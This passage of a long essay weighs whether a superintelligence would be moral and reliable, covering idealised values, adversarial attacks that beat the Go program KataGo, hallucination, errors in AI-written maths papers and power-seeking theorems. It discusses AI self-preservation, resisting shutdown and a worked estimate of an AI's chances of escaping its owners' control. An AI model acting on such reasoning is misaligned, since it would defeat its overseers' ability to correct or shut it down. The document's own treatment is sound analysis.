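Morality might demand too much. If the correct theory requires producing as much pleasure as possible, the AI might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom therefore also considers "moral permissibility", under which the AI picks the morally permissible action that humanity's CEV would prefer. If morality allows sparing the Milky Way for people and using other galaxies for pleasure, the AI could do that. But some theories permit only the best action, and if one of those were true, moral permissibility would offer no more protection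 than moral rightness.

### Whether a better reasoner would find moral facts

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Realism gives the strongest reason to trust a superintelligence on moral questions, because a better reasoner should be better at finding such truths. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) sets out the argument that, other things being equal, more intelligent people reason and learn better and know more, and that this should apply to morality too. It cites Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis.

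This is weak evidence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won Nobel Prizes in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. Many other leading scientists were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, which gave them reasons other than their intelligence to oppose the regime. Dung himself concludes that a superintelligence could have bad goals.

A realist might instead attribute persistent disagreement about ethics to the limits of human brains. Bostrom speculates that philosophy has advanced slowly because people are barely able to do it at all. If so, disagreement would be unsurprising even if ethical questions have correct answers.

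People who disagree about calculus can work through a proof, but moral arguments start from premises such as "suffering is bad" or "promises matter", which people defend mainly by appealing to their intuitions. If evolution and upbringing have distorted those intuitions, a system that learned ethics from human writing might reason flawlessly from bad premises. Moral realists need to explain how the system would notice that its premises were bad.

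MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that finding moral truths would not guarantee acting on them. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong has some motivation not to steal. If they are right, people might avoid learning moral truths that would motivate them to make sacrifices. Externalists think a person could believe stealing is wrong and not care, in which case people might learn those truths and ignore them.

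Anti-realists deny that there are mind-independent moral truths. They can accept that a superintelligence would correct factual mistakes, expose contradictions and find better means to people's ends. But in their view, after that it would have no further fact for choosing between Stern's δ and Nordhaus's.

Yudkowsky's own view, in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, is harder to classify. He thinks "right" refers to a fixed question that people ask, roughly how to protect others from harm and help them enjoy life, along with about a thousand other concerns. Arguments can change people's values, but the whole process depends on a particular human starting point. A superintelligence might answer this question much better than people can, but only if it tried to.

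### How the idealising is done

Some anti-realists hold that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value. This view allows people to be wrong about their own values without requiring moral facts independent of them. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that what the idealised version would value depends on how the person is idealised.

Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with all the relevant information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which he says are a little like happiness but probably not conscious. He can't explain their appeal. The ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has just become an alien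 with different tastes.

More information does not settle the question, because the values a person ends up with may depend on the order in which they learn things. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although the novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Whether his idealised self is an egoist or an altruist depends on whether reading the novel counts as part of the idealising or as brainwashing.

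People might choose a procedure for idealising their values by consulting their present attitudes, but these can conflict or be mistaken. They might instead ask which procedure their idealised selves would choose, but this is circular, because the answer depends on which procedure idealises them. A bad procedure could also produce people who approve of it, just as someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

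There is also no obvious place to stop reflecting. If ten copies of a person reflect for a thousand years, a hundred copies could reflect for a million, and further copies could check each of their steps. In practice, people can stop when more reflection seems unlikely to be worth the effort. That is reasonable when reflection is a way of finding an answer, but in the theory Carlsmith is discussing, an answer is correct because reflection leads to it.

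Carlsmith considers two replies. Many procedures might produce roughly the same result, or it might not matter much if they don't. Hardly any version of him would want to maximise the amount of helium in the universe, so his idealised selves might still agree well enough to guide many decisions. Even so, he concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give these hypothetical selves.

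### Whether reflection would converge

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even under good conditions. They accept that people today agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is little evidence of what people value for its own sake.

Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences would both cure malaria. But with far more advanced technology, the first might want to put everyone into a state of undifferentiated bliss in which they had hardly any preferences, which the second might think worse than ordinary life.

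MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same place are still close together after ten metres, whatever direction each took, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If their paths differ by 5 degrees, the gap grows from less than a metre to nearly nine miles.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same destination. Students who start with different guesses about a sum end up with the same answer, because arithmetic determines it. If moral realism is true, moral facts might similarly lead people to the same view, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that realism makes convergence more likely. But they also argue that the correct view would probably seem strange to most people, which would make them less willing to follow it.

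If realism is false, they see little reason to expect convergence. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to decide which experiences are most pleasant and how to compare them. A computer could support a vast range of experiences that nobody has had. A small difference in their answers could lead the two people to want very different futures.

Past moral progress doesn't settle the question either. Attitudes to slavery and democracy have converged in much of the world, but people naturally regard a trend towards their own values as progress. The causes of this convergence may also be temporary. Slaves and disenfranchised people campaigned for their own rights, which chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do.

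Access to superintelligent advisers would not necessarily help people agree. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might train AI advisers to help them pursue the values they already have. If many people consulted the same system and then agreed, this could show that it had found good arguments, or only that it had influenced them all in the same way. Advisers trained separately on different material would provide a better test of whether the arguments were good.

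MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both would think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with conventional values might keep the Milky Way while total utilitarians use the other galaxies. A superintelligence could be very good at finding such deals without knowing which moral view is correct. But people might use threats to get better terms, and those with nothing to offer would depend on others caring about them.

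### Checking philosophical answers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries that if a superintelligence claimed to have solved ethics, people would have no reliable way to check. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) and other essays, he argues that nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to say what makes it work, so engineers cannot easily program an AI to do it well or tell whether it has.

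If people train a system by rewarding philosophical arguments they find convincing, it may learn to produce convincing arguments whether or not they are sound. Philosophy has no proof checker like Lean to catch the bad ones, and very few settled questions on which to test a system.

One possible test is to train a model only on texts from before 1750, when comparatively few Europeans condemned slavery, and see whether it comes to condemn slavery. Success would show that the system could use premises available at the time to reach a conclusion that most people now accept. It would be evidence of moral insight only for those who already think the modern view is correct, and it would provide little evidence of how well the system judges questions on which people today may be wrong.

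### Using the morals of admired people

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks it is a mistake to look for a deeper morality. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), he suggests choosing a group of admirable people who have died and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI cannot manipulate their opinions. Davis offers this only as a minimum standard, which should stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving people.

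Davis considers Bostrom's more ambitious approach unnecessary and very dangerous. A superintelligence might decide, like the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that human beings are vermin, and replace them with a worthier species. Even if the true theory of morality supported this, he thinks people would be entitled to resist. He would feel safer with an AI that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out its own.

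*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a reply on the EA Forum, calls the proposal a reasonable candidate but argues that it has many of the same problems as CEV. Someone has to choose the people and combine their opinions. The AI also has to work out what they would have thought about things they never imagined, such as tiny robots that give wild animals morphine to relieve their suffering. The reply also suggests a loophole. An AI could build a second AI with slightly weaker moral safeguards, which people unfamiliar with AI might have considered foolish but not immoral.

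The choice of people matters most where moral views have changed. A group from 1700 might have tolerated slavery and objected to religious freedom. Davis can reply that almost any plausible group would have condemned exterminating humanity, and that his standard needs to be reliable only in such extreme cases. His standard is therefore much less demanding than CEV, which requires predicting what people would want after much further development.

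Davis also thinks that understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, since a system would need it to follow a story or manipulate anyone. Language models have supported this part of his argument because, as Heylighen notes, they absorb human values along with knowledge from their training text. Davis then says he sees no technical difficulty in getting a system that understands human morality to follow it, but under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a system could understand morality perfectly and still pursue other goals.

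An AI that followed Davis's rule perfectly still could not use it to decide whether to build the flood barrier, because few admirable people would seriously disapprove of a council for building one or for spending the billion dollars on schools instead.

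## How reliable today's superhuman and frontier systems are

Many of the questions a superintelligence would face have definite answers, though others, such as whether to build a flood barrier, depend partly on values. AI systems already outperform people on some questions with definite answers, so researchers can measure how often these systems still go wrong. Board games give some of the clearest results because the rules determine who has won.

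### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In 2022 KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself, was the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches ahead from the most promising moves. Programmers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

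Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo:

1. The adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to a later version of KataGo or to one that searched further.

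The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and trained a second adversary.

This program found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

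| KataGo's visits per move | Games the second adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each, but they show that more search helped KataGo without solving the problem. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversarial program that beat KataGo was a very weak Go player and lost to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so no single scale of playing strength can describe all four.

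KataGo was also badly calibrated in these games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often changed that estimate only one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

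### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the new version at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again and tried two others.

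| Defence | Results of newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|
| Practise on hand-made ring positions | One won 91% of games at 512 visits. Another won 56% at 65,536 visits against a later version. |
| Alternate between training attackers and training KataGo, for nine rounds | The last attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits. A separate one won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. |
| Replace the network with a different type, a vision transformer | One won 78% at 65,536 visits. |

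The defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced. After nine rounds it beat all the earlier attackers, but most of the new attackers that succeeded used slightly different rings. Human players found these no harder to handle than the original. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular shapes but had not learned the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured.

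Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might protect the program, as might letting it keep learning during an attack. They tested versions of KataGo up to May 2024. KataGo has since gained support for transformers, but their third experiment suggests that a new type of network would not be enough by itself.

KataGo's lead over people in ordinary play also has limits. In 2026 the Go champion Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, apparently without using a trick of this kind.

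### Chess programs against exact answers

Losing to a trained opponent shows that a program has a weakness, but not how often it chooses a wrong move in ordinary positions. To measure that, researchers need to know the right move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) defines perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position, as judged by an exact solver. It uses the games Connect Four and Chomp, for which such solvers exist. The paper warns that a program may win most of its games and still miss optimal moves.

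Researchers have solved chess only for endgames with few pieces, and have stored the solutions in tables. In 2021 Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller compared these tables with the moves of Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that learned in much the same way as KataGo. Searching ahead corrected most of its network's mistakes, but not all. *Impartial Games* (2022) notes that Leela can use such tables during play, which easily fixes the problem in these endgames. In other positions, Leela still has to rely on its network and search.

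*Chess AI* (2021) tested the judgement of the chess engine Leela on a famous puzzle with a forced checkmate. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding it. Its network had rated another move about twice as likely to be best, and the search then spent 92.5% of its effort on that move and only 7.4% on the correct one. In most positions, this selectivity helps Leela find good moves after examining far fewer positions than its rivals.

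Researchers can also find errors without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used 400,000 positions from real games to test whether the chess engine Leela gave matching estimates for positions that should have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image. Leela sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, so at least one must have been wrong.

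### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon for work such as programming. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, records how often a model completes each one, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

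In 2026, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the same kind of curve would give the following results at higher levels of reliability.

| Chance of success | Length of task |
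|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and the 99% figure is especially doubtful because failures on very short tasks may have unusual causes. A higher 50% horizon would not necessarily mean a higher 99% horizon. If the 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would fall to less than a minute.

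How much the gap matters depends on how hard it is to check the model's work. A programmer with a good automatic test can run a model several times and keep a version that passes, so a 50% success rate may be enough. A hospital that couldn't check a treatment plan would need a rate much closer to 99%. METR's time horizon also doesn't show whether people would do better, because METR bases the length of a task on how long it took the people who completed it.

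### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A success rate also doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two cases with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that answers 110 every time has a bias of 10 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have an average squared error of 100. Error-incoherence, the paper's term for the share of that error that comes from variance, is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

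Averaging many answers removes nearly all of the second model's error, giving almost exactly 100, but the first model's answers still average 110. In discussing safety, Hägele and colleagues compare failures caused mainly by bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures caused mainly by variance to industrial accidents.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models tended to be more consistent on easy tasks, but less consistent in several experiments with harder ones. In an artificial task designed to test the idea, variance accounted for a growing share of the error as model size increased. The researchers conclude that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate error from variance.

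However, variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as its total error falls. If a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, variance makes up 25% of its error. If a larger model has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 6, that share is 75%, although the total error is four-fifths lower. The study measures how consistent outcomes are on particular tasks, which is only indirect evidence about goals. A system with a fixed harmful goal might appear inconsistent because it pursues that goal by different means each time.

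### Why language models state falsehoods confidently

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), traces hallucinations to two stages of training.

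In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that this would lead to errors even if every training document were true. To produce only valid statements, a model has to tell valid statements from invalid ones, and some facts follow no pattern it could learn. Knowing a million people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help anyone work out another person's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

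The second stage makes the model more useful, and developers often judge the results by tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues suggest announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

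$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose one point on average by answering, and would do better to say "I don't know".

Calibration measurements fit this account fairly well. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice test differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average before the second stage, and by about seven points afterwards. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, was released in 2025, the leading models answered fewer than one in ten correctly while usually stating high confidence. Those models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

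An earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has limited relevance to a superintelligence. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theory counts a statement as a fact only if it could appear in the kind of documents the model learned from. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" in this sense whenever it produces something absent from Wikipedia, so a true and important discovery would count as an error.

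### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

Mathematics is a favourable case for reliability, because Lean can check formal proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

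According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors. OpenAI had released a much smaller batch in August, described in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and every result in that batch came with a Lean certificate.

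Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae reports that outside experts spotted the error in the withdrawn papers.

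Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only errors that were found in the first day and were serious enough to force a withdrawal. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without formal proofs.

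Checking unformalised results is slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Checking a random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate than waiting for complaints. If experts checked 60 randomly chosen results and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%.

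People still have to check that formal proofs match the claims made about them. In September OpenAI released a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. People who read the paper may therefore not have read the proof that Lean checked.

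OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and described this as part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. After the Lean code appeared, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the announcement was extremely misleading. The official description of the problem accepts a weak form of existence only if the solver also establishes further properties, and Woit says that OpenAI proved only the weak form. His objection is to the statement that was proved, and he does not claim that the proof contains a mistake.

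The 722 manuscripts also give a poor idea of how often the model succeeds, because OpenAI chose which results to publish. If all 372 problems were among the 4,000, the model produced a result worth publishing for about 9% of the 4,000. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids this difficulty by fixing the problems in advance. They chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, allowed each AI system $300 of computing per problem, and accepted only Lean proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). The two success rates are not comparable, since Bloom picked these problems partly for their difficulty and the models were different. But nobody would accept a proof that failed this test, whereas a hidden error in an unformalised manuscript might mislead other mathematicians for years.

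### When the answer key is wrong

Most tests of AI models compare the models' answers with a key that people wrote. Such a key can be unreliable even when experts prepared it, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A revision in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

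| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Some of the errors may have been in the questions rather than the answer key. But if every problem Epoch corrected or removed from Tier 4 had a wrong answer there, a system that solved all 50 original problems would have scored only 62%.

Errors in a test's answer key matter more as the systems being tested improve. Suppose the key is wrong on ten of 100 problems. A system that is right 70% of the time disagrees with the key on about 37 problems and is right on only seven of them. A system that is right 99% of the time disagrees on about 11 and is right on ten. An examiner who marks every disagreement as a mistake is therefore usually correct about the weaker system but usually wrong about the stronger one.

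The same test could barely distinguish a system that is right 99% of the time from one that is always right, since the first would score about 89 and the second 90. Replacing the answer key with another AI system's answers might not help, because the two systems might share mistakes.

Epoch's review suggests that AI is better used to point out suspicious problems for people to examine. This works as long as people can follow the explanation. On questions too hard for any expert, they would need a formal proof, an experiment or some other check that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

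### How far this evidence extends to a superintelligence

None of these systems is a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues warn that a superintelligence may be very different from what people would expect by extrapolating from today's systems. Its theoretical upper limit, AIXI, is better understood, but they accept that a significant gap remains between theory and current practice.

The Go results show that a system far better than people on average can still have weaknesses that people can exploit. But KataGo is unusually limited. It was trained only on Go, and its network doesn't change between games, so it can lose to the same trick repeatedly. A superintelligence should be able to learn the defence from a short explanation, as an amateur can.

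Wang and colleagues' method also required a copy of KataGo for the adversary to practise against. The owners of a superintelligence might not let outsiders practise against it. When the adversary played two other superhuman programs without practising against them first, it won only 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against the other.

A general system may also have more weaknesses than a Go system. An opponent in Go can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone who wants to mislead a general assistant can send it any text or image, or change the data it relies on. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in such open-ended settings than in Go.

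The evidence from language models is harder to extrapolate to a superintelligence, because many of their errors may disappear with better training. Time horizons have lengthened quickly at both levels of reliability. A superintelligence could look up a birthday or say it doesn't know, so Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't imply that it must make false statements. It might still guess if its developers had rewarded guessing.

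Measuring reliability would remain difficult even if a superintelligence made very few errors. Examiners would need about 3,000 representative questions, all answered correctly, to show with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than once in 1,000 answers. If the answer key were wrong on 1% of those questions, a perfect system would appear to have made about 30 mistakes.

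## The assumption of optimality in arguments about AI risk

The Go program KataGo beats professional players but loses to amateurs who know how to capture its rings of stones. Yet several well-known arguments about AI risk treat a superintelligence as if it would make no mistakes. They assume that it would find the best plan for its goal, that people could not foresee its errors, that theorems about optimal agents apply to it, or that it would improve itself until it reasoned perfectly. Some of these arguments would work just as well if the system were far better than people but still made mistakes.

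### The best plan for making paperclips

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The best plan for that goal would use all the matter the AI could reach, including people's bodies.

The example depends on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that some means are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals would probably pursue them. One is staying in existence, since an agent with a goal for the future has a reason to be there to work towards it, even if it places no value on its own survival. Another is keeping its present goal, since an agent that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them. Bostrom also lists greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goals so that potential partners could trust it to keep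 a bargain.

An agent can see the use of such means without being an optimal planner. Most people, for example, work out that money is useful for many purposes. Bostrom says only that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the reasons for pursuing such means.

A plan can also be very poor by the AI's own standard and still be fatal to humanity. The Earth makes up about 0.0003% of the mass of the solar system, so an AI that turned the whole Earth into paperclips and then broke down would have killed everyone while leaving more than 99.999% of the available matter unused.

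Optimality matters more for the claim that such an AI would certainly kill everyone. An optimal planner would take every gain, however small, so it would spare people only if they were worth more to it alive. A very good but imperfect planner might overlook a small gain, or wrongly decide that a conflict with people was not worth the risk. If a system is better than people but not optimal, the example shows that catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely.

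### Errors that people cannot predict

Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency is less demanding than optimality. An agent is efficient relative to people if they cannot systematically predict its errors. In his example, a superintelligence could not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but people should not expect to be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If they had a good reason to think so, the system could presumably find the same reason and correct the estimate. Similarly, if people can think of a better plan than the one they expect the system to follow, they should expect it to follow that plan or a better one.

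KataGo, for example, was not efficient relative to the researchers who had studied its weakness, because they could predict that it would overestimate the safety of its rings.

Arguments that people could never set a trap for a superintelligence have to assume something like efficiency, meaning that people cannot predict its errors. But people could lose a conflict even with a system whose errors they can predict, if they cannot exploit those errors. For example, a beginner at chess may know that a grandmaster plays one opening badly and still lose every game.

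The consequences of an error also matter. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success each time it tries to escape its owners' control. If nobody notices the failures, it has a 64% chance of escaping within twenty attempts. If each failure carries a 50% chance that the owners notice and shut it down for good, its chance of ever escaping is less than 10%.

### What the theorems on power-seeking require

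In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the idea of instrumental convergence mathematically. Their agent moves between states that give different rewards, and an optimal policy is one that earns as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. For example, suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and only the final outcome counts. A state that leads to one outcome has a power of 1/2, a state with a choice of two has 2/3, and a state with a choice of three has 3/4.

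Suppose an agent has to choose between a left path that leads to one outcome and a right path that leads to a choice of three. The rewards are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the rewards of any two outcomes gives an equally likely set of rewards. If there are no ties, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent goes right three times in four.

Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a moment in the video game Pac-Man when going left means immediate death. Staying alive gives access to thousands of other outcomes, so it is optimal under most sets of rewards. Being switched off also prevents an agent from reaching other outcomes, so they conclude that optimal agents would tend to avoid it.

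They acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, and their theorems cover only optimal policies. But the agent at the fork does not need to be optimal to turn right most of the time. Suppose it estimates each reward with some error and picks the outcome with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent of the rewards and, like them, exchangeable, each outcome is still equally likely to have the highest estimate, so the agent still turns right three times in four. It does so even if the errors are so large that its choice is effectively random and it gets the best outcome only one time in four.

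Other kinds of error do change the result. If the agent fails to notice two of the three outcomes on the right, it compares one outcome on each side and goes right only half the time.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a more general result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They replace optimality with a property they call retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their simplified version of Pac-Man, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, and the agent's settings assign these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

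| Utility of death | Utility of the cherry | Utility of the apple | What a maximiser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

For each setting that leads to death, swapping death's utility with that of either fruit gives a setting that leads to survival, so twice as many settings lead to survival. In general, if each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has *n* counterparts of its own that lead to the larger set, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set. The result applies to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, and even to choosing an outcome at random, but not to a program that always goes left whatever its settings.

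An agent still needs some skill to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. A learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards could send it elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores the temple far better. A good explorer takes a key in the first room if it is worth more than a sword in another room, and goes for the sword if the rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be easier to retarget.

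The agent also has to plan ahead. Suppose only one of the game's five opening moves is safe. An agent that chooses moves by their immediate reward will usually pick one of the other four and die. An agent that chooses by the final outcome will usually pick the safe move, because that move leads to far more outcomes.

### Objections to the theorems

An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal only a third of the time. This can happen when seeking power means taking a detour. For example, suppose a long road leads to a junction that connects to towns A, B and C, while a short road leads only to A and B. The junction offers more choice, but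 the short road is better for anyone whose favourite town is A or B.

The theorems also give equal weight to every arrangement of rewards, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. If designers made the left outcome best in 99 of 100 systems, optimal agents would go right only 1% of the time. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but point out that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

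In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what an instrumentally rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open later. He found no similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

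In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises several challenges to using the leading theorems as evidence that AI systems would disempower humanity. The fork illustrates one gap, because the agent that goes right keeps more options open without anyone else losing anything. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower others.

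These objections concern an agent's goals and its surroundings, so they would apply equally to a perfect planner. The theorems' reliance on optimality was a smaller problem, and Turner and Tadepalli largely removed it. They say their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

### Where an intelligence explosion might stop

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that discussions sometimes assume that this process would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. Writers then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes six kinds of ceiling, most of them lower:

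- **Intelligence itself:** even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments. It could also lose a sufficiently unbalanced game and fail to predict chaotic systems.
- **Resources:** a system that used its resources perfectly would still have only the matter and energy it could reach.
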